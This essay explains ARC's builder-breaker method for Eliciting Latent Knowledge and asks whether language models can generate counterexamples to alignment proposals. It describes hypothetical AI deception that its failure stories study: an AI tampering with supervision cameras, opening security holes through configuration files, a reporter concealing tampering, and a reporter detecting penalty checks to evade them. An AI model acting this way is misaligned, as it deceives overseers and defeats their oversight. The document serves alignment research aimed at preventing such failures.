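# Language models as breakers: generating counterexamples to alignment proposals

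## The builder–breaker method and the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that try to do what the people in charge of them want. In theoretical alignment work, a researcher writes an alignment proposal and looks for ways it could go wrong before anyone builds it. The proposal describes a way to train an AI (what data to use, what to reward, what to penalise) and gives a reason to expect the resulting AI to behave well. The builder–breaker method organises this work as a game. The builder proposes a training strategy and defends it, while the breaker looks for a situation in which the strategy would produce a badly behaved AI. One researcher can play both parts. Now that language models can follow technical arguments, a researcher can also give the breaker's part to a model, but it is unclear how well this works.

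### Algorithms and failure stories

Paul Christiano now heads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mostly on alignment theory. In March 2021 he described his research method. He would think of a training algorithm that might produce an aligned AI, then try to think of a failure story: a plausible, step-by-step account of how the same algorithm could produce an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. If he found one, he changed the algorithm.

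Christiano worked this way because most techniques for avoiding such misalignment depend on unsettled facts, such as what neural networks learn, how they generalise to new situations and how they change as they get bigger. He wanted an algorithm that would work however those facts turned out, so he rejected an algorithm if he could find one plausible story of how it would fail, even an unlikely one. He also rejected algorithms that would cost far more than ordinary training, since developers under competitive pressure wouldn't use them.

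Christiano tested whether a story about how an algorithm could fail was plausible by making it more specific. For example, in one story an AI hacks the cameras people use to supervise it. In a more specific version, the AI might change some configuration files in a way that opens a security hole no human understands, and send an innocent-looking email that brings in an outside attacker. Sometimes the added detail exposes a contradiction, which rules the story out. If it doesn't, the story is a reason to doubt the algorithm. Christiano put the chance of finding an algorithm that survives this test at 25–50%, which he thought high enough to justify trying.

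### The SmartVault

Later that year, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described the method as an explicit game between a builder and a breaker, and applied it at length to a single problem. That problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), is how to train a model to report what it knows, including facts that humans cannot check.

Their toy scenario is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate all the machinery, so an AI operates it. The AI's core is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People rate some of the forecast videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI searches for the actions whose forecast gets the best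 rating.

Many of these action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so people rate them by how the video looks. A plan that stops the thief gets a good rating, but so does one that leaves a convincing fake in place of the diamond or alters the camera to always show a diamond. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them, partly because sufficiently sophisticated plans might defeat those too, and partly because an owner who keeps adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system is already in a bad position.

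The predictor, though, has to get the video right. If the camera will still show a diamond because a plan swaps in a fake, the predictor's computation must reflect the swap somewhere. In this sense, the predictor "knows" about the swap. To access this knowledge, the developers add a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in ordinary language. Any human can understand the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", however exotic the robbery was. If the honest answer is no, the owner can reject the plan without learning how the robbery would have worked.

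Getting the honest answer is the hard part. When ARC announced the work, it said the core difficulty was learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

### One complete round

The builder first tries what most people would, which is to train the reporter only on easy questions. People get fooled in the hard cases, so nobody can label those reliably. For example, a weak AI could operate the vault, so that human labellers can follow everything that happens and any attempt at tampering is clumsy enough for them to notice. The builder hopes that a reporter that answers these questions correctly will still answer honestly when humans can no longer understand the plans. Christiano and colleagues found this plausible on its face, because the predictor already has to understand the situation, and translating that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer.

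The breaker replies with a test case, a hypothetical world in which the strategy might fail. The test case only has to specify details that affect whether the strategy works, which here are how the predictor and the human labellers reason. The breaker supposes that they use different Bayes nets.

A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, or nodes, with arrows that show which variables depend directly on which. Each node has a rule that gives the probability of its possible values once the values of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) are fixed. Multiplied together, the rules give the probability of any complete state of affairs:

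$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

Inference means fixing the observed nodes and computing the probabilities of the other nodes' values. The predictor fixes the nodes for the first part of the video and for the actions, then infers the rest to predict the second part of the video. Its other nodes might represent anything from the voltage on a wire to whether the diamond is in the room. The human labellers see both parts of the video and the actions, infer the remaining nodes of their own net, and use those to answer questions.

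Now the builder has to say which reporter the training should produce in this world. The builder wants the direct translator, which converts what the predictor has inferred into the terms of the human's net. Suppose the human net has a node for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault" and "in the robber's pack", while the predictor's net has a node for every point in space that records what is there. The direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and answers with the human description that covers it.

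The breaker then describes a different reporter that the same training could produce. This is the human simulator. It ignores nearly everything the predictor has inferred and takes only the video and the actions. It then works out what a human who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer. Asked whether the diamond is in the room, the two reporters would respond like this:

| Situation | In the training data? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
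|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief carries it off in plain view | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| A fake replaces it and the video looks normal | No | "No" | "Yes" |

Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how far the reporter's answers are from the labels. People produced the labels by looking at the videos and actions, so the human simulator reproduces them by construction. The direct translator also reproduces them wherever the labellers were right, and the builder chose easy cases so that they would be right. Both reporters therefore have the same loss, and the data does not favour the honest one. If a labeller makes even one mistake, the data favours the human simulator, which copies the mistake.

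This doesn't show that training would find the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues say only that it isn't obvious which of the two would emerge from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network in small steps to lower its loss. Under their rules, that uncertainty is enough to require a new or revised proposal from the builder.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" agrees that no real network reasons by inference in a tidy Bayes net. It argues, however, that a predictor could work this way without any logical or physical impossibility, so a strategy that claims to work in every case must handle it. It adds that real, messy networks will probably do something similar some of the time, and reports that much the same counterexamples applied in the other simple test cases tried. I expect many readers to find that last point more persuasive than the argument that a strategy must work in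 every possible case.

### The rules of the game

Each round has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker proposes a test case in which the strategy might fail.
3. The builder describes the reporter they hope the strategy will produce in that test case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that it could produce instead.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible, for instance by asking for more detail until an inconsistency appears, or by showing that the strategy would produce the wanted reporter after all.

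If the builder wins the argument, play returns to step 2 and the breaker needs a new test case. If the breaker wins, the builder needs a new strategy, though in practice they can often revise the desired reporter first. A failure story that survives step 5 is a counterexample, provided it is specific and consistent enough to defeat the proposal as the builder intended.

Most rounds are informal. The builder usually begins with a rough idea that could grow into many strategies, and the breaker tries to defeat all of them at once. The builder fills in details only if the breaker fails, and those details give the breaker more to attack. Both sides may leave things vague as long as they could make them precise on request, much as a mathematician leaves steps out of a proof.

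Christiano and colleagues hoped the game would end in one of two ways. Either the builder finds a strategy that nobody can break on paper, which is then ready for experiments, or the breaker finds a test case that breaks every strategy anyone can think of and undermines the intuition that ELK should be possible. They played several more rounds, with richer training data and penalties designed to favour honest reporters, and found no strategy that worked in the worst case. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists.

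ARC later changed its approach to ELK and hoped to use mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag cases where a model's output looks good for an abnormal internal reason. A researcher at ARC has written that this work is mostly on hold and that nobody has managed to turn the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The game's vocabulary is still in use. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), for example, uses the direct translator and the human simulator to explain a new proposal, in which developers train a language model under oversight of varying quality and then, at deployment, ask it to behave as if an ideal evaluator were watching. A breaker would presumably start by asking what the model has learned to treat as "ideal".

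### Why one bad case is enough

Worst-case reasoning means rejecting a proposal if it fails in any plausible situation, however unlikely. The main reason for doing this is that a strategy could fail suddenly. For example, one that depends on people being able to outsmart the AI may work until the AI reaches about human level and fail soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to invent a replacement.

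There are also practical reasons to use the method. Thinking of one story in which an algorithm fails is often easier than working out how the algorithm would behave in general. Researchers can use small artificial cases like the vault, and can try many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one. Christiano and colleagues also believe the game gives theorists a feedback loop, which sceptical machine learning researchers often say alignment theory lacks. If theorists try to make an idea precise and cannot, they count that as a failure and learn from it.

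In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski describes the game as more or less the ordinary method of philosophy made explicit. Demski treats it as cooperative, since both players want a plan that avoids catastrophe, with one guarding against accepting a bad plan and the other against discarding a good one. On this view, a good counterexample rules out as many similar proposals as possible. Demski adds that the game doesn't require worst-case reasoning. A builder can argue that a proposal will probably work, but must then state the assumptions that make a given counterexample improbable.

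A commenter on Demski's essay objected that the game pushes people to plan around one speculative danger after another, until they are considering only a small and contorted set of the possible solutions. For example, developers might train an AI to imitate human data, then reward it for approaching a diamond. The AI might come to care about diamonds, or about the process that hands out rewards. The commenter thought that experiments could narrow this down, and worried that a breaker's story would lead people to abandon simple reinforcement learning (training by reward) before anyone had run them. Demski replied that the builder is free to make exactly this argument in the game, and that any tendency to treat counterexamples as decisive may be a fault in how people play. Demski seems right about the rules, but the worry about how people play remains, and it matters more when counterexamples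 become easy to produce.

### Giving the breaker's part to a language model

A language model could greatly reduce the work of producing counterexamples, because the breaker only writes text and needs no training run or laboratory. A model can write dozens of failure stories in the time a researcher needs for one. It is also trained on text from many fields, which should help because finding a counterexample often means noticing that a difficulty from one field applies in another.

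People suggested using language models as breakers well before the models were good at it. In 2022 Ought, the organisation that developed the research assistant Elicit, ran a *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks*, partly to find out whether language models could already help. One suggestion, *Task: Why does Eliezer Yudkowsky think this approach is doomed?*, proposed a model that takes a description of an alignment approach and returns the objection that Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of such approaches, would make. Another contributor wanted a critic that reads an objective and names what would really maximise it. For example, if the objective is to compress sensory data, an AI could encrypt the data and then reveal the key, so that what had looked like noise could be compressed very well.

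Models now do a good deal of alignment research. Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that models can increasingly automate ARC's technical work, and he advertises for someone to lead the effort. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on AI agents that worked as alignment researchers on ten measurable failures. On deception, the agents' best method beat ideas from experienced human researchers.

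Unlike those agents, a breaker has no numerical score to improve. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating research that people can check by experiment or by formal methods, and separates it from "conceptual" alignment research, where they can't. Attacking a proposal on paper is mostly conceptual work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Despite the automation at ARC, Christiano warns that conceptual research by AI may remain "slop" that models have optimised for short-term performance. High scores on other tasks don't show that a model can do a breaker's work. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) observed that benchmarks mostly test whether models can produce solutions, and seldom whether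 they can construct a counterexample to a subtly wrong one.

A model's counterexample may be fluent but invalid, because it contradicts itself or attacks a proposal that the builder never made. In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), language models repeatedly attacked and repaired definitions of concepts. The paper found considerable agreement between humans and models about what makes a good counterexample, but notes that even well-trained people can disagree. Running the game for longer made the definitions longer but not necessarily better.

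A language model's counterexamples may not be new. The human simulator was published in 2021, and Demski shows how far it generalises. Whenever people teach an AI by feedback, the feedback fits an AI that has learned the intended lesson, but it also fits one that has learned to model the people giving it. A language model can generate this objection to almost any proposal that relies on human feedback. The objection will often be correct, but a builder who has read the ELK report will learn nothing from it.

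## What a failure story needs to count as a counterexample

A language model can write a failure story about any alignment proposal, so readers need a standard for deciding whether the story defeats the proposal. Christiano and colleagues gave one for ELK. The breaker has to describe a reporter that gives a bad answer despite knowing better, which means arguing that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. A story can fail on any of these points and still look convincing. The three near-misses below are invented and set in the SmartVault.

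### Understanding, error and knowledge

Suppose that in every training example of camera tampering, someone touches the camera, for instance by painting over the lens or cutting the cable. A thief then breaks into the vault's network and replays old footage. When the owner asks whether anyone has tampered with the camera, the reporter answers "No". The reporter may have learned that "tampering" means touching the camera, in which case it truthfully answered a different question and the story doesn't show concealment. The breaker can repair the story by adding that the model can predict what people would say about almost any hypothetical case, including whether replayed footage counts as tampering. Christiano and colleagues accept that ability as enough for understanding.

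Suppose a thief saws off a third of the diamond and leaves the rest, and the reporter says the diamond is still in the room. People would disagree about whether the report is false. Christiano and colleagues give a similar borderline case, in which someone replaces the diamond's atoms one by one with other carbon atoms over many years. They contrast it with a quick swap for a fake, which is a clear case of theft. The owner doesn't have to follow how the theft happened, but must easily understand the fact in question.

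In the last near-miss, a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect replica before the recording begins. The swap never affects what the camera shows, so the predictor forecasts the video equally well whether the stone is real or not, and never infers which it is. The reporter's answer that the real diamond is there is unambiguously wrong, but the direct translator would give the same answer, because the predictor contains nothing about the swap to translate. The breaker would do better to make the swap part of the plan that the predictor is evaluating. The evidence that a model knows about an event is strongest when it correctly predicts the event's visible consequences while reporting that the event didn't happen.

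Christiano and colleagues offer a checklist for whether a model knows a fact, because they have no formal definition of knowledge and don't expect one before someone solves the problem. Among other things, the fact must matter to how well the model does its main task, and some feature of the model's computation must track the fact and improve the model's predictions by doing so. In this case, the model's output must also fit the world better than it would if the reporter's false answer were true. The replica story fails this last check because the forecast would be just as good if the stone were real. A builder may still argue that a model that passes every check didn't really know the fact, and people then have to use their judgement. Christiano and colleagues think this does little harm for now, because existing proposals fail in cases where nobody doubts what the model knew. They would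 count it as significant progress if a builder found a strategy whose only remaining failures were debatable.

A breaker can sometimes rescue a borderline story by asking why something looks the way it does instead of what it is. In one example, Bob has tiny machines in his brain. Alice asks him for a random number, and the machines make him say "7". A reporter that attributes this to chance hasn't failed, because people expect no further explanation of a random choice. Then Alice asks for the capital of France. A machine has replaced the part of Bob's brain that would remember it, and makes him say "Paris". A reporter that says Bob learned the answer in school is clearly wrong, because people do have an explanation for such answers and this time it is false. Exotic technology therefore makes a counterexample only if it falsifies something that people already believe about the situation.

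### The four parts

The breaker must also explain how training could produce the bad reporter. A full counterexample has four parts:

1. a test case, which says how the AI reasons and how the people who supervise it reason;
2. the behaviour that the builder intends in that test case;
3. the bad behaviour that could appear instead;
4. a reason why training would select the bad behaviour.

In the first ELK round, these were the two Bayes nets, the direct translator, the human simulator, and the fact that both reporters fit the labels equally well.

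In the test case, the breaker may choose anything the builder has left open. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a red team with the same freedom. The red team is a group that looks for weaknesses in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, and it may set any free parameter in that argument. Developers can also give the team unrealistic advantages to make the test more conservative.

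A failure story can easily leave out the intended behaviour, but without it nobody can say that the strategy fell short. The breaker only has to make the intended behaviour clear for one test case. Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't say in general how a direct translator should map the predictor's concepts onto human ones, or even why such a mapping should exist, so they choose test cases in which the right translation is obvious. They would reject a story in which the supervisors believe that miasma (bad air) causes flu and ask the AI whether miasma was present at a party, because the supervisors' idea of miasma is too vague for the question to have a definite answer.

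A counterexample differs from a mere possibility mainly in giving a reason why training would select the failing model. Suppose a reporter answers every question correctly, except that it says "banana" when the year is 2022. If the training data contains nothing from 2022, this reporter fits it perfectly. Christiano and colleagues don't use such reporters as counterexamples, because they expect realistic regularisation (pressure during training towards simpler or smoother solutions) to prevent them. The human simulator is harder to dismiss, because it follows the same procedure that produced the labels.

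It is less clear how strong the reason has to be. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* points out that people often conflate two arguments for pessimism. A misaligned AI looking for a way past its overseers is an adversary, so stopping only some of its strategies achieves very little. Gradient descent isn't an adversary, so if training could produce a dangerous model but almost never would, showing that one exists settles little, because what matters is how rare such models are. Christiano and colleagues ask for less than evidence about rarity. In the first ELK round, a tie between the two reporters was enough. A breaker can partly meet the stricter demand by saying what would make the bad behaviour easier to learn, for example that it is simpler or takes less computation.

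In a 2021 discussion of Christiano's method, another researcher proposed an all-purpose failure story. Developers train a model without thinking of some circumstance. The model learns a rule that works in every circumstance they did think of but fails in that one, which then occurs. The researcher thought this story met Christiano's standard of plausibility. Christiano replied that he basically starts from such a story, but then wants to know what about the rule and the circumstance leads to disaster. He would say what kind of model the training had produced, then try to refute himself by finding a different model that does better in training or is easier to learn. The other researcher still felt unable to reproduce Christiano's judgement about when to stop. A language model could fill in the all-purpose story for any proposal, and the builder would have nothing to fix.

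### Why a costly proposal counts as broken

ELK also requires that a solution use only a little more computation than ordinary training, and that the resulting model run about as fast and do its main task about as well. Ideally, the extra computation would grow more slowly than the computation needed for training itself. If the breaker can describe a world in which the honest reporter takes vastly more computation to train, the proposal has failed, even though the AI in the story never deceives anyone.

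A suggestion posted under *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC's contest announcement, failed for this reason. It proposed rewarding the AI during training for thinking in concepts that people can understand, so that it never develops an alien picture of the world. Another commenter replied, with some hesitation, that the best predictor might be an incomprehensible one. Developers who insisted on familiar concepts would then get worse predictions, and competitors who didn't would overtake them. The commenter granted that the idea might work in practice if the penalty was small and developers coordinated, but ARC wasn't looking for a solution of that form.

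*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* defends assumptions as strict as this one by comparison with cryptography. Cryptographers assume that someone reads every message, though they know this is usually false, because a method that works under that assumption also works when nobody does. Researchers can likewise look for a cheap solution while accepting that developers might well coordinate, or that governments might make them. A breaker should still make clear whether a proposal is unsafe or only expensive, because a builder might answer a complaint about expense with a more efficient version of the same idea, which would not help against a story about deception.

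### Adding detail until something gives

Christiano tests a failure story by making it more specific, but this process has no natural end. A computer scientist who claims that an algorithm is slow on some network can write down the whole network, but a failure story is about the world, which nobody can write down in full. The least specific story says only that the algorithm fails and everyone dies, which is too vague to refute. The most specific would list all of the AI's billions of parameters. Christiano works between these extremes. He will add detail in any direction, but only a limited number of times before he accepts that the story seems plausible. His bar is low, since he treats a story as plausible until someone shows otherwise.

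Christiano gave a worked example, using a proposal called imitative generalization, in which the check did find a contradiction. Ordinary training searches for whatever model best predicts the data, whether or not people can understand it. Imitative generalization searches only among descriptions of the world that people can understand and use to make predictions themselves. It favours descriptions that people find plausible and that help them predict the data, such as what a camera will show next. Christiano hoped that people using the chosen description could also tell whether someone had hacked the camera.

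One can write the score of a description $z$ as

$$\text{score}(z) = \log P(z) + \log P(\text{data} \mid z)$$

where $P(z)$ is how probable people find the description beforehand, and $P(\text{data} \mid z)$ is how probable it makes the observed data.

In the failure story, the AI models the world entirely in terms of things like atoms, and predicts human behaviour by simulating the atoms in people. The camera's recordings are stored on a computer, which is also made of atoms, so the AI can read them from the simulation. Let $L$ be the low-level facts that this requires, and let $H$ be further facts that connect atoms to things people care about, like diamonds and hackers. Adding $H$ doesn't improve the predictions, so $P(\text{data} \mid L, H) = P(\text{data} \mid L)$. But a longer list of claims can't be more probable than a shorter list that it contains, so $P(L, H) \le P(L)$. Including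 $H$ therefore can't make the description more probable given the data, and makes it less probable unless $H$ is certain given $L$. The search returns $L$ alone, and people get a description that predicts every pixel but from which they can't tell whether the diamond is there.

Christiano found that this story was impossible. The computer running the simulation is part of the world, so a complete simulation would have to include every atom of that computer along with everything else, and no computer has room for that.

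The proposal was safe only briefly. An AI that can't simulate everything must treat some parts of the world in a rough, high-level way, but its model could still be lower-level than the one people use. More realistically, Christiano thought, it could be simpler than the human model and alien to it. The trouble with $H$ then returns:

| Part | First story | Repaired story |
|---|---|---|
| Test case | The AI simulates the whole world from its atoms | The AI mixes rough heuristics with concepts that people don't share |
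| Intended behaviour | The search finds a description that covers diamonds and hackers | The same |
| Bad behaviour | The description predicts the video and leaves them out | The same |
| Reason for selection | Facts about them make the description less probable and don't improve prediction | The same |

Christiano concluded that something like the repaired story could probably happen, though he acknowledged that more detail might reveal another contradiction. He then went back to improving or replacing the proposal.

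The first story was inconsistent, but that didn't mean the proposal had survived, because the contradiction was in the test case and the reason for selection didn't depend on it. A language model may likewise get a detail wrong in a story that reveals a real weakness. Before rejecting such a story, a reader should check whether the argument still works with the faulty detail replaced.

### What the builder can say in reply

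Besides looking for an inconsistency, the builder can demand that the breaker add something important that the test case leaves out. For example, Christiano and colleagues model human knowledge as a Bayes net, and say a builder could fairly point to a feature of human learning that this model lacks and ask for a test case that includes it.

However, a breaker can sometimes keep a story consistent with little effort. One counterexample from Christiano and colleagues depends on the AI knowing things that people couldn't have found out through ordinary science with reasonable effort. If the builder asks whether people could learn about some feature of the world by running a particular experiment, the breaker can say no, and do the same for the next suggestion. Christiano and colleagues couldn't see how a builder would catch such a breaker in a contradiction, but they left open the possibility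 of a general argument that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can.

The builder can also reply that the story violates a fair assumption. For instance, Christiano rules out stories that require the AI to be too weak, because he only needs to align models that can use language and roughly understand what people want. Another candidate is the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds roughly that people with aligned AI can copy whatever strategies a misaligned AI might use to gain influence. In the main part of their work on ELK, Christiano and colleagues also assume that the human labels contain no errors. They think there are plausible ways to make errors rare, that the problem is hard even without them, and that a strategy that robustly worked on perfect labels would probably tolerate a few mistakes. A story that depends entirely on one careless labeller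 doesn't defeat a proposal under this assumption.

Christiano expects failure stories to get stranger as they become more concrete, and he accepts this until a story contradicts something about reality that an alignment method might reasonably rely on. He then wants to state that assumption and explain why it excuses the failure. A feeling that the story is strange is not enough. The builder should then have to keep to the assumption, because one invoked only to refute a particular story does not defend the proposal.

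Sometimes the builder drops the part of the proposal under attack. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a former ARC researcher objected that ARC had no clear line between the facts about a neural network that its method must explain and those it may take for granted. In a 2026 reply, someone back at ARC said the method now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system.

### From rough objections to probabilities

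Demski sees the builder and breaker as partners, and asks more of a breaker than a valid objection. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* describes an early game, in which plans and objections are informal, and a late game, in which both are formal. A breaker who thinks a whole plan is doomed should say so early, with a counterexample that shows why. If the breaker makes only a fiddly technical objection to a rough plan, that is good news for the builder, because it suggests the plan is plausible on its own terms and needs working out in detail. Demski makes an exception for cases where the breaker suspects the plan is hopeless but can find only technical faults.

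When a human colleague raises only a small technical objection to a proposal, that is encouraging, because they have probably looked for a bigger one. Drawing the same encouragement from a language model's technical objections would be risky, since a model may raise small points just because they are easy to write.

Demski gives the breaker two jobs. The first is to show that an assumption is implausible by describing a plausible situation in which it is false. The players can then ask how probable that situation is. The second is to find a gap in the reasoning by describing a situation in which every stated assumption seems to hold and the outcome is still bad. The builder then has to supply more argument or another assumption.

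Suppose the builder's argument needs at least one of several coins to land heads, and the breaker says that they might all land tails. In worst-case reasoning, that defeats the argument, but Demski would work out the odds. With ten fair coins, the chance of all tails is $(1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.1%, which may be too high if the result is a catastrophe. With billions of coins, it is negligible. Real failure stories rarely have such clear odds. Demski adds that one improbable counterexample may indicate many others like it, which together are too probable to ignore.

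### Whether worst-case stories rule out too much

Probabilities don't fully address the concern of TurnTrout, the commenter who feared that failure stories would drive people away from simple reinforcement learning. TurnTrout agreed that people who had to choose a training scheme tomorrow should add up the probabilities of failure. But researchers deciding what to work on can reduce their uncertainty first. When a breaker says that an AI might learn to model the process that rewards it, TurnTrout would ask which training conditions make that happen.

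Demski compared the game to a search in which the players examine promising options in more detail, and return to options they had set aside if the promising ones turn out worse. If the breaker exposes a testable assumption, the builder can test it next. TurnTrout accepted much of this, and agreed that the complaint was about how people play the game.

Demski and TurnTrout still disagreed about how much a test on today's networks would show. Demski doubted that anyone could confidently generalise from such tests to much more capable systems, because a large enough network might, by chance, contain a part that models the network's training process before training begins. Training would then have to actively favour the wanted behaviour over that part. TurnTrout answered that one could make this argument against any loss function. TurnTrout also expected training to build simple features first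 and those features to steer what the network learned later, so the AI might already care about diamonds by the time it could model its training.

Demski would consider the worry about hidden deceptive goals basically resolved if researchers had a measure of simplicity that reliably excluded models of the training process and was compatible with their other aims. As far as Demski knew, people had tried to make that argument, but nobody had succeeded.

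## Counterexamples that people had already found to ELK proposals

ARC's work on ELK and the prize contest that followed produced counterexamples to more than twenty kinds of proposal. ARC published them online, and Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explained the problem to general readers in July 2022. A language model may have read all of this in training, so anyone claiming that its counterexample is new has to know the existing ones.

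### Better labels

The human simulator fits the labels as well as the direct translator does because the labels record only what people conclude from the video and the actions. One fix is to get labels from someone who knows more. In Christiano and colleagues' first strategy after the baseline, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people who are watching, and then labels what happened.

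Suppose people could think of a hundred software vulnerabilities in the camera. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, checks for those, and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer gets the question wrong, so the direct translator has an advantage.

The breaker responds with a better human simulator, which draws the best inferences it can from everything people know. It finds vulnerability number 9, as an observer who checked all hundred would. It misses one of the operator's tricks only if the predictor missed it too, and then the direct translator also gets the question wrong. The two reporters are therefore tied again, and they differ only when the AI exploits something that no human knows, such as an effect in transistors that corrupts memory under conditions that look harmless.

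The builder could then try to teach people about transistors. AI assistants would propose hypotheses and design experiments so that human knowledge keeps up with the predictor's. The assistants might themselves be misaligned, but Christiano and colleagues assume, in the builder's favor, that methods for keeping them honest all work. In their counterexample, learning through science takes more computation than training the predictor. Gradient descent and science acquire knowledge in different ways, and there is no reason to expect both to need the same effort to learn the same things. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation to train than a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. ELK allows only a little extra computation, which may run out before people have learned what the predictor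 knows. A human simulator that matches what they have learned by then will still fit all the labels.

Imitative generalization would spare people the work of doing science, and they could label the data with whatever model of the world it found. But as in Christiano's story about atoms, the best model may not represent diamonds or robbers, in which case people couldn't use it to label them.

### Ontology mismatch

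Christiano and colleagues call this last difficulty an ontology mismatch, meaning that the AI's basic concepts don't match human ones. In the textbook case, people think about solid objects and the AI thinks about atoms. They find this case useful for simple examples but don't consider it very likely. An AI might instead use higher-level concepts than people do, for example by predicting society from principles about memes without any reference to individual people. They worry most about a messy mismatch, in which people wouldn't recognise what the AI uses as a set of concepts at all. Large language models already gave them some reason to worry, since people could recognise only some of the computation inside them.

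A mismatch doesn't show that ELK is impossible. Suppose aliens are simulating our universe, and they hand us the program along with a renderer that shows us walking around. Science might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the program's rules, but with the program in hand, people might work out within a few years which parts correspond to everyday things. The right correspondence might be obvious once they found it. Christiano and colleagues want the builder to describe how people would recognise the right correspondence in any model of the world that the breaker proposes, rather than hope it will be obvious. Without that description, a search for a reporter that gives plausible answers could return the human simulator again.

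*Prizes for ELK proposals* states that all of ARC's counterexamples are based on an ontology mismatch. A language model that answers a proposal by describing an AI with alien concepts has therefore only stated the premise those counterexamples share. It still has to explain why the proposal fails under that premise.

### Penalties on the bad reporter

If the labels can't separate the two reporters, developers can look for a structural feature of the human simulator and penalise it:

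$$\text{total loss} = \text{loss on the answers} + \lambda \times \text{penalty}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight on the penalty. Both reporters answer the training questions equally well, so the one with the lower penalty has the lower total loss.

A penalty on complexity should favour the direct translator over the human simulator, at least if the predictor is small, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the direct translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor. With a larger predictor, the human simulator stays the same size but the translation may keep getting longer, so the penalty could end up favouring the human simulator.

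Christiano and colleagues work this out for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they think in terms of objects that move, flicker or decay in familiar ways. The direct translator must store the exact pattern of cells for each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator stores only how the objects behave, and its length grows more slowly. If the objects are big enough, the penalty favours the human simulator.

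**Computation time.** To answer a question, the human simulator has to run inference in the human model, while the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred. But the lookup takes longer as the predictor grows. In the Game of Life, for example, the translator has to check every cell of a pattern.

This counterexample also requires the human simulator's reasoning to be fairly easy. Some questions, such as what an encrypted message says, are too hard for the simulator, but the direct translator might also fail on them, so they might give it no advantage. Christiano and colleagues thought that a clever set of training questions might still make simulating people computationally demanding enough to favor the direct translator, but left this open. If a builder has found such questions, a language model that repeats the standard objection is wrong.

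**Late variables.** The human simulator needs the finished video, which the predictor computes last. Suppose a thief takes the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen later tears on camera. The direct translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has computed it, but the human simulator can't report it until the predictor has also computed the tear. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter for using results from late in the predictor's computation.

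The breaker defeats this penalty by imagining a very competent thief who first alters the camera so that nobody could ever notice a theft, and who steals the diamond only if that works. At this point the predictor may not yet have computed whether the diamond will be stolen, but it has already computed that people will believe it is safe. A bad reporter could stop as soon as it finds an argument that either the diamond will be safe or people will think so. This lets it answer sooner than an honest reporter, but its answer is wrong.

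**Working with many predictors.** A direct translator is specific to one predictor and would produce gibberish with most others. The human simulator works with any predictor that represents the videos in the same way. Developers could penalise reporters that work with many predictors, but a bad reporter can avoid the penalty by checking that it has the expected predictor and answering nonsense if it doesn't. To do this, it must store a description of the predictor. That adds little to the reporter's length if the description is short, as it could be for the Game of Life, which has only three rules however large the grid is.

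**Inconsistency.** People could also compare the reporter's answers across many situations. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the vault's AI normally has a 1% chance of stopping a thief and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that all looks well. The predictor knows, but people don't, that repeatedly accessing a certain place in memory, which looks innocent, raises the chance of tampering to 49%.

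After that action, the diamond looks safe about half the time. People consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely, so the human simulator reports each in about 25% of cases. If the two reports were unrelated, they would coincide in about 6% of cases, but the human simulator hardly ever reports both, because one is enough to explain the video. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases and a successful defence in 1%, without this negative correlation. Developers could penalise reporters that show the correlation.

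A bad reporter could learn to search for these patterns and adjust its answers to hide them. The computation this requires depends mostly on the human model, so with a large enough predictor it may be less than honest translation requires. Christiano and colleagues describe their argument here as far from watertight. In experiments from 2026, Anthropic trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal computation, to find what the model represents as true. Some combined a consistency requirement with training on easy questions, but performance fell when the data contained a prominent feature other than truth. The experiments didn't test the human simulator, but this result suggests that consistency can fail to single out the truth in practice too.

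### More sensors and more experiments

Other researchers soon suggested ways to catch the tampering itself. In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, Christiano described how ideas from David "davidad" Dalrymple, Rohin Shah, Ramana Kumar and John Maxwell could fail. He claimed only that these failures were possible, and doubted that anyone had expected the ideas to be free of counterexamples.

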